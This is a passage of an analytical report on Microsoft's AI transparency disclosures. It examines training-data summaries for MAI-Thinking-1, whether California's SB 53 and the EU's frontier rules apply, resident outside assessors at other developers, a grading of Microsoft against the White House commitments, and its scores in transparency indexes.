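The summary for MAI-Thinking-1 shows both the value and the limits of such a form. Microsoft AI discloses that it used conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, except those of people who had opted out and some other groups. It removed identifying information, then used the conversations after the main training, including as starting points for reinforcement learning. Copilot users would probably want to know this, but the 2026 edition's box on the model doesn't mention it.

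Other answers are much less informative:

| Question on the form | Microsoft AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Did it use personal data? | It follows applicable laws and best practices |
| How did it avoid or remove illegal content? | It follows applicable laws and best practices |
| Which private datasets did it get from third parties? | The deals are confidential |
| Which web domains did it use most? | A description of the types of site, languages and countries |

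The first answer is neither yes nor no. There may be a legal reason, because California's definition of personal information excludes much of what is publicly available, but Microsoft AI could have explained that. The last answer is a bigger problem. The European Commission's template calls for the names of the top 10% of domains, measured by how much content the company collected from them. Microsoft AI says that its top 10% include news outlets, blogs and scientific publishers but names none, so a newspaper can't tell from this answer whether its articles were in the data.

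Microsoft AI's documents are also hard to reconcile. In the technical paper, Microsoft AI says it used no open-source training datasets for the main training, but the summary lists publicly available datasets such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Perhaps the paper means datasets that others had already prepared for training AI. The dates are harder to explain. Microsoft AI gives July 2025 as the training cutoff in the June model card, but lists datasets collected as late as July 2026 in the August summary. It may have trained the model further before the public preview, though the summary doesn't say so.

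The June card for the private preview also states that the provider has not supplied a public data summary. AB 2013 may already have required one, depending on whether a private preview makes a model publicly available. The summary is dated August 12, the day Microsoft put the model on the EU market.

### Whether the frontier rules apply to Microsoft

Training-data summaries contain little information about whether a model is dangerous. Two other sets of rules address that, and both cover models based on how much computation was used to train them.

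California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Microsoft easily meets the revenue condition, so whether these duties apply to it depends on whether it has trained a large enough model.

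The safety chapter of the EU code uses the lower threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51 of the AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) discusses this threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that a larger one doesn't.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the most likely Microsoft model to qualify. The earlier estimate of about 7 × 10^24 operations left out reinforcement learning, which counts toward both thresholds. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, provides figures that help to show how much difference this could make. From the technical paper, Lockwood infers that the main training took 459 hours of productive work on 8,192 chips. This gives a rate for each chip:

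6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ÷ (8,192 × 459) ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 operations per hour

The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. At the same rate, the model would have passed the EU threshold in about 16 days and the Californian one in about 480. The real times would probably be longer, because chips usually do less useful work per hour in reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models in this stage and then combined them, so it ran more than one job. Even three jobs of the largest size, running at once, would have needed about 160 days to reach 10^26 operations. According to the data summary, Microsoft AI first used the training data in March 2026, and it released the model on June 2. SB 53 therefore almost certainly doesn't cover MAI-Thinking-1. A few weeks of reinforcement learning could have been enough to reach the EU threshold, so whether the model falls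 below it is much less certain.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) shows that the company's cyber model is based on MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on MAI-Thinking-1. If MAI-Thinking-1 crossed the threshold, regulators might have to consider whether the models built on it have the same status.

Microsoft doesn't give its own total for training computation in the data summary or the 2026 edition. The code's documentation form includes that figure, but companies provide it to regulators and don't have to publish it. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. That list would be the simplest way for an outsider to settle the question.

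Microsoft now also uses the same laws internally to decide which models get the Framework's first assessment. A model below every legal threshold may therefore go without both the public reporting and the internal assessment, unless Microsoft built it by heavily fine-tuning another model.

Reselling other companies' models doesn't normally bring these duties either. When Copilot Cowork runs on Claude, for example, Anthropic, as the developer, has to report on the model. But SB 53 could apply to Microsoft before its next large release, because it also covers developers that have begun training a model above the threshold.

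### What the frontier rules would make public

SB 53 creates four main duties, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Covered developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it. The law also protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

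Microsoft already publishes a framework, which it says it revised partly in response to California's frontier AI law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presented a similar framework shortly before the law took effect. The requirement to report on each model would change more at Microsoft than the framework requirement. Each report has to include the results of risk assessments and describe the involvement of third parties, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025).

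The European safety chapter is more detailed, but more of the information goes to regulators. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template to help companies follow the chapter, with sections on model reports, independent external assessors, serious incidents and public documentation. A November version by METR (2025) also marks the parts that come from SB 53, so one document can serve both sets of rules.

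The table compares what each would add to Microsoft's transparency reports if a Microsoft model were in scope.

| Missing from the transparency reports | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Results of frontier risk assessments | Public summary before release | Full report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What outside evaluators did | Public summary of their involvement | Details in the report to the AI Office |
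| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state, not the public | Report to the AI Office |
| How the company protects model weights | General approach in the public framework | Details for the AI Office |
| Number of releases refused or delayed | Not required | Not required |

The requirement in the first row would make the most difference. To release a covered model in California, Microsoft would have to summarize what it found, rather than publish only a short box on the model's main risks and a promise of careful testing. It could still remove trade secrets and information that might endanger the public, but it would have to give the reason for each kind of redaction. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

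Ordinary documentation can omit details that SB 53 reports must include, such as a model's languages, types of output and restrictions on use. In the June card for MAI-Thinking-1, the entries for supported languages, output formats and acceptable use policy all carry a notice that the provider has not supplied the information. Microsoft AI wrote the card for a private preview of a model that SB 53 probably didn't cover, so it didn't break the law by omitting these details.

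Both sets of rules focus on severe risks, so even full compliance would add little information about wrong answers, emotional dependence or the ordinary privacy failures that Copilot users have encountered.

### The Hiroshima process report

Microsoft has also reported on its AI governance through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began in 2023. The OECD runs the reporting framework and publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions about subjects such as risk assessment, security, incidents and labeling of AI-generated content.

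Microsoft says it submitted a voluntary report under the first version in 2025. Unlike Microsoft's own transparency reports, this one lets readers compare Microsoft's answers with other companies' answers to the same questions and see if Microsoft left out a subject. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a company can answer a question about testing by describing its process without giving any results.

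Version 2.0 came out in May 2026, with new questions on AI agents and other subjects. Microsoft contributed to the group that developed it. More than 50 organizations have promised to report under this version, but Microsoft doesn't say in the 2026 edition whether it is one of them. A second report would let readers see how Microsoft's answers had changed.

### Resident assessors at other developers

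The company decides what outsiders see in all these disclosures, which is a weakness. In fall 2026, two other developers announced arrangements that give outsiders more freedom to look for themselves.

Anthropic was the first to bring in resident assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, it announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

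OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Eighteen unnamed firms and institutes, and agreements with government bodies |
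| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Depends on the model's risk; may be access to the model or a review of internal tests |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes | None described |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Not stated |

The comparison with bank examiners is helpful but imperfect. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behavior, and they usually keep their findings confidential. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but it can tell the public what it finds. Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so the assessors depend on the companies' continued cooperation.

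Different limits on publication affect different kinds of findings. If an assessor discovered that a company had released a model before finishing a required test, a narrow redaction might remove technical details without hiding the early release. A broad definition of confidential information could hide much more, and even a short delay could keep the finding from customers until after they had adopted the model. An agreed scope could prevent the assessor from looking at the question at all. On the published terms, METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems stronger in these respects, while OpenAI's includes a wider range of organizations.

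Microsoft doesn't describe an equivalent in the 2026 edition or the Framework. Both came out before these announcements, so they can't show whether it has considered one since. In the Framework, Microsoft promises to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators "where applicable", but it doesn't promise them a right to publish. It also says the Framework is subject to "independent internal audit". Internal auditors work for Microsoft, though they may be independent of the teams that build models.

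Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may indirectly help Microsoft's customers, since Microsoft sells products that use those companies' models. An assessor at Anthropic, for instance, could find a dangerous capability in Claude before the model reached Copilot Cowork. But neither arrangement covers Microsoft's added safeguards, release reviews or MAI models. An assessor inside Microsoft could check those, starting with whether MAI-Thinking-1 went through the first frontier assessment and what the results were.

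## Checking the reports against the White House commitments

Microsoft has no resident assessors like those Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, so outsiders have to check its promises using published documents. The eight White House commitments are the obvious place to start, because Microsoft signed the same text as six other companies and can't revise it from one report to the next.

The check uses three grades:

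- **Confirmable:** people outside Microsoft can establish that it did the main thing it promised, either from a public source it doesn't control or by trying it themselves.
- **Asserted:** the evidence comes only from Microsoft.
- **Not addressed:** the editions offer nothing that clearly belongs to the commitment.

The grades rate the evidence, not Microsoft's conduct. A company could keep a promise perfectly and still get "asserted".

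| Commitment | What the editions offer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red teaming | 2024: NewsGuard's test of Designer and plans for more outside testing. 2025: 67 operations. 2026: more than 100 operations and 18 outside organizations | Asserted | Microsoft doesn't name the 18 organizations or publish their findings |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | 2026: work with the Frontier Model Forum, and agreements with American and British government institutes | Asserted | Membership lists can show that Microsoft takes part, but not what it shares |
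| 3. Security of model weights | 2026: better control of passwords and sensitive data in AI development | Not addressed | The passage doesn't mention weights |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2025: how the MSRC handles reports. 2026: more than 11,000 submissions | Confirmable | Researchers have described reporting Copilot flaws, which Microsoft then fixed |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | 2026: watermarks, and metadata that records where content came from | Confirmable | Anyone can generate an image and inspect its metadata |
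| 6. Public reporting on models | All three: counts of documents on the limits and proper uses of products | Confirmable | The documents are public, and outsiders have graded some of them |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 2026: papers, the ASSERT testing tool and funding for 18 university laboratories | Confirmable | Anyone can read the papers and run the tool |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 2026: speech recognition for African languages, fraud prevention for older people and AI training for schools | Asserted | Partners could confirm the projects, but Microsoft gives no independent measure of their results |

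The four confirmable commitments all produce something that outsiders can see or use. Red teaming, information sharing and the protection of model weights mostly happen in private, and they are the commitments most relevant to severe harm.

Two of the "confirmable" grades are generous. The commitment on flaws includes an incentive to report them, and the researchers' accounts show that the reporting channel works but don't show that Microsoft pays for reports. On marking, the 2026 edition describes "scaling readiness" to mark content across relevant products, which could be true even if some of those products don't mark anything yet. Confirming that one image generator marks its output would not show that the other products do.

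The commitments on particular models may not cover any model Microsoft has built. The July 2023 text, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". MAI-Thinking-1 is almost certainly covered if that means the frontier of July 2023, but not if the frontier moves, because it trailed its best rival on all eight benchmarks in its main comparison. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the standard to each company's own most advanced model. The table follows the spirit of that later wording, because otherwise Microsoft could meet several commitments by never building the best model in the world.

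### Security of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Under the commitment, companies should therefore store weights in a suitably secure environment and limit access to people who need it for their jobs. They should also have an insider threat detection program as strong as the protection for their most valuable trade secrets.

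The automated scanning and tighter identity controls that Microsoft mentions in the 2026 edition could well protect model weights, but Microsoft doesn't say so. In the governance chapter of the 2025 edition, Microsoft says only that the Frontier Governance Framework draws on best practices for "safety and security mitigations". The Framework itself has rules on weights, but those rules aren't evidence that Microsoft follows them.

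Wang and colleagues found enough elsewhere to give Microsoft two of three possible points. They took the evidence from an update that Microsoft prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, where it described security controls for models and restrictions on access. Microsoft missed the point for an insider threat program. Two out of three was still a good result, equal to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because most companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the higher figure because it doesn't develop frontier models.)

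Microsoft's score is hard to interpret because of the model it was based on. The researchers assessed each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, whose weights have since been made public. At the time, the most valuable weights in Microsoft's care were probably those of OpenAI's models, which it ran for customers. That changed with MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's own proprietary general-purpose model. A summary of security practices from 2023 provides very little information about how well Microsoft protects this model.

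Some secrecy is necessary here, and even a perfect security record is weak evidence, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file. But Microsoft could state that it has an insider threat program for its models without describing how the program works. Anthropic disclosed that it has one, and Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could do more, since at least one company met each of the three requirements.

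### Public reporting of capabilities and risks

Whether Microsoft reports enough about its models depends mainly on which documents one reads. The commitment covers capabilities, limitations and uses, as well as safety evaluations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

For Phi-4, Microsoft earned five of the seven points that Wang and colleagues derived from this list. The technical report included safety tests, but none on CBRN threats, so Microsoft didn't get the point for safety evaluations. The researchers also found nothing on societal risks.

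MAI-Thinking-1 would probably do better on both. Its technical paper compares how well the model refuses CBRN requests and reports how far attacks on hate and fairness fell after fixes. The researchers' criterion is evaluations that "target severe safety risks", which a refusal test arguably does. But the commitment also covers dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft AI left tests of those out of the release. The model's documentation of uses was at first worse than Phi-4's. The Phi-4 card listed intended and out-of-scope uses, while the June card for MAI-Thinking-1 had an empty entry on acceptable use.

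Almost none of this is in the transparency reports. The 2026 edition has a box of about 100 words on MAI-Thinking-1, and someone who checked the commitment against that edition alone might conclude that Microsoft had barely reported on the model. The technical paper supports a much more favorable view. Microsoft's model documentation as a whole therefore merits the grade "confirmable", but the annual report contributes little beyond counts and links.

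### How researchers scored the sixteen signatories

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed outside check of the commitments, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text, and checked them against evidence the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

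Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Microsoft | All 16 companies | Main evidence credited to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% | The work of its AI Red Team |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% | Membership in the Frontier Model Forum and a US government consortium |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 (67%) | 23% | The 2023 update for the UK summit |
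| Outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 (100%) | 34% | Rewards for finding flaws in its AI products, including Copilot |
| Marking content | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% | Watermarks in synthetic speech, image metadata and work on a shared standard |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 (71%) | 64% | Phi-4's technical report and model card |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 55% | Safety and privacy tools, and work with the child protection group Thorn |
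| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 (67%) | 35% | A health research program and AI skills training |

Microsoft came fourth, behind OpenAI with 25 points, Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Only one point separates each company from the next, so different but equally reasonable decisions on two or three indicators could have moved Microsoft to first or sixth place. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, almost a quarter, often because the commitments are vague.

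Red teaming was Microsoft's weakest commitment, although it is one of the subjects its transparency reports cover most fully. The researchers gave a point for internal testing but none for coverage, because Microsoft's PyRIT framework didn't include the risk that a model might act autonomously or copy itself. They also gave no point for outside testing. They concluded that Microsoft was building up its capacity for it but hadn't made clear whether external experts had tested its models. This is the only place where they cite the 2024 transparency report, the first edition, as evidence about Microsoft, so that report earned no points.

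Half of Microsoft's points came from other documents, six from the UK summit update and five from the Phi-4 technical report and model card. This is partly because the first edition appeared seven months before Phi-4 and could not have described that model's tests. The researchers also list only one or two sources for most indicators, so the edition may contain evidence that they found elsewhere first. Still, an annual report on responsible AI should be the first place to look for such evidence.

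The 73% score measures how much of the commitments Microsoft had publicly documented by the end of 2024, not the share of its promises it kept. The researchers used only what companies said about themselves, and one sufficiently clear statement could earn a point. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behavior conflicted with them. A company may also have missed points for work it did but didn't publish anything about.

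Microsoft would probably score higher if the study were repeated. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and Microsoft has since signed a memorandum with the institute's successor, CAISI. The 2026 edition's account of outside testing might also earn the point that the 2024 edition missed. With both points and no other changes, Microsoft would have 24 of 30, or 80%.

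### Microsoft's place in the transparency indexes

The White House text doesn't describe what a good report should contain. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) offers a standard based partly on the White House commitments and on reporting in other industries. It proposes that developers publish structured reports at regular intervals, with essential information about their models. The digital rights group Access Now has counted more than 85 internet and telecommunications companies that already publish some kind of transparency report.

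Microsoft's series meets the requirement of regularity, with one edition each calendar year. It is only partly structured, because the four NIST headings have stayed the same but Microsoft chooses what to report under them each time, so a reader can't look up the same question in every edition. The biggest difference is that the proposal is about models, while Microsoft's editions are mainly about its own procedures and leave most facts about individual models to other documents.

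Microsoft has filled in a structured report of this kind at least once. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to answer 100 questions about a flagship model, including its training data, computing power, risks and use. Fourteen developers took part. Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small model with public weights, and could contest its initial score before the index was published in May 2024.

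The paper places Microsoft among nine developers near the average of 58 out of 100. Eleven of the fourteen developers scored below 65, and only the two weakest were more than one standard deviation below the average, so Microsoft's score must have been between 44 and 64. The score doesn't reflect the first transparency report, which came out in May, because the companies submitted their answers in February.

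*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft declined to take part. It scores six other companies that hadn't submitted a report, including Anthropic, but not Microsoft. Microsoft's last score in the index is therefore from May 2024, for a model it has long since replaced.

The new index would have been a much better test of the White House commitments. It added questions on how companies prevent model theft, what they have promised governments, and which outside organizations tested a model before release. Microsoft's transparency reports are weakest on these points.

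Wan and colleagues don't say why Microsoft declined. They list some reasons companies gave, without naming the companies. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit businesses that sell mainly to other companies. The second excuse is hard to accept, since the three highest scores all went to such businesses, led by IBM with 95.

The average score fell from 58 to about 41, but the drop doesn't show how Microsoft would have done. The researchers had made the test harder, with 55 new questions and only nine unchanged ones.

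A more recent score comes from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. It rates the documentation of 39 models with 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 31 out of 42, tying for third place with seven other models. The average was 26.9, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, came first with 38. This is a good result for Microsoft, but it concerns one older model and can't show whether Microsoft documents its MAI models equally well, or whether what it wrote about Phi-4 is true.

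These scores are also less independent than they appear. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on the study of the commitments and on both editions of the index, and all three use yes-or-no indicators based on a similar method. The three papers' broad agreement that companies disclose too little is still persuasive, because each paper lists its criteria.

### Promises from one edition to the next

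The White House commitments are so vague that Microsoft's own plans are sometimes easier to check. In the first two editions of its report, Microsoft announced several plans that readers could check on later.

| Plan | Announced in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of highly capable models | 2024 | The 2026 edition mentions eight specialist firms and institutes, without names |
| New information on training data in the second half of 2025 | 2025 | Microsoft published data summaries for several models |
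| Finer-grained metrics with scorecards | 2025 | The 2026 edition's account of governance and reviews has no scorecard |
| Software that automatically records training details for model documentation | 2025 | The 2026 edition describes better internal tools but doesn't mention this one |
| Updates to the Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | Microsoft published a revised version in early 2026 |
| More flexible risk management | 2025 | Microsoft rebuilt the Responsible AI Standard and automated the first step of release reviews |
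| More annual reports | 2025 | The third edition came out in September 2026 |

Microsoft most clearly kept its promise about training data. In the 2025 edition, it said it planned to provide "new information detailing the content used for training" its general-purpose models. It published the summaries required by California's law before January 1, 2026, meeting its own deadline. Readers have to follow links to find the summaries, and some of the answers are evasive, but the information is new and public.

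Microsoft may have built the scorecards into the internal tools that its leaders use to follow risk trends, but nobody outside the company can use them there. The public figures have not become noticeably more detailed. Microsoft added breakdowns of Sensitive Uses cases and of reports to the MSRC, but it stopped publishing failure rates in its main release case studies.

The law probably explains much of the difference. European and Californian rules required the training-data summaries, and Microsoft acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its plan fitted "upcoming regulatory requirements". No law required scorecards. Two promises are too few to prove a pattern, but the result is consistent with legal deadlines being more effective than the annual report at getting information published.

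### Which figures changed

Comparing the editions' figures is harder than comparing their promises, because Microsoft keeps changing what it counts.

| Change | Figures |
|---|---|
| Dropped | People working on responsible AI; number of champions; generative AI's share of Sensitive Uses cases; hackathon projects; failure rates before and after safeguards in release case studies; the claim that the AI Red Team tested every flagship model; the claim that no incident came from a malfunction |
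| Redefined | Attendance at optional training; documents on the limits and proper uses of products |
| Moved to a new period | Yearly counts of generative AI release cases and Sensitive Uses cases, which leaves half a year uncovered |
| Kept | Completion of the compulsory conduct course, in all three editions; AI Red Team operations, in the last two |
| Added in 2026 | AI agents' share of Sensitive Uses cases; submissions to the MSRC and a breakdown of the resulting cases; number of outside testing organizations |

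Some of these changes are reasonable. A separate figure for AI agents is now warranted, and the new product cards replace an older format, so Microsoft can't be expected to count Transparency Notes indefinitely.

Losing a figure matters more when it could have embarrassed Microsoft. A failure rate can rise, and a single untested release can disprove a claim to have tested every flagship model. The number of red-team operations is much less risky to report, since it will usually rise as the company grows. Microsoft may not have planned this, but a company that quietly drops awkward figures at each annual review will end up with a report full of numbers that are unlikely to embarrass it.

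The usual remedy is to publish the old and new figures side by side for a year. For the reviews, Microsoft would have had to add one number, covering January to June 2025. It could also list the figures it has discontinued and explain why it dropped them, which would take about half a page.

### Whether self-reporting can show adherence

Critics of self-reporting argue that figures a company chooses, defines and collects itself can't prove that it keeps its word. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify in advance what evidence would be enough, and that companies' disclosures be verifiable. They also show why a company's own verdict isn't enough. After checking the text of the commitments, they rejected Meta's claim that its public documents about models counted as sharing information with other companies. They also rejected Salesforce's claim to credit for a bug bounty,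 which the company hadn't said covered its AI systems. The companies may not have meant to mislead anyone, since vague promises are easy to interpret in one's own favor.

Microsoft's reports have the same problem. Nobody outside the company has audited the number of release reviews or red-team operations, and an audit would show only whether the counts were correct. For example, an auditor could confirm all 100 or so red-team operations without learning whether they covered the riskiest models.

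Supporters of regular reporting can reply that it puts claims on record, where others can test them. For example, the 2025 edition states that no incident in 2024 came from a malfunction. Outsiders could compare that claim with the report, relayed by Korman, that Copilot's audit logs already had gaps that year. A specific statement also gives the Federal Trade Commission a stronger basis for action than a vague promise.

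Some evidence suggests that public measurement changes the behavior of companies, including Microsoft. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' systems again about a year later, the gaps had narrowed considerably, but systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had large gaps. Other causes are possible, but the contrast suggests that publishing the results helped. The transparency index seems to have had a similar effect in 2024, when developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 questions.

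In both cases, though, outsiders chose the questions, and the companies couldn't swap them for easier ones. That supports outside measurement more than self-reporting. Reports can hold a company to its statements only if the statements are specific enough to be wrong and the company keeps making them. Microsoft's two boldest claims, on red-teaming coverage and the causes of incidents, each appeared in one edition but not the next.

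The critics are therefore right that the reports don't establish that Microsoft keeps the White House commitments. Microsoft hardly tries to show in them that it protects model weights. But the reports should be improved rather than abandoned, and Microsoft could make one improvement with little work. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and links each one to what the company has done. Microsoft could put a similar table in its next report, with a row for each of the eight White House commitments and each of its own fourteen. The company could cite outside evidence where it exists, note where there is none, and keep the same rows every year.
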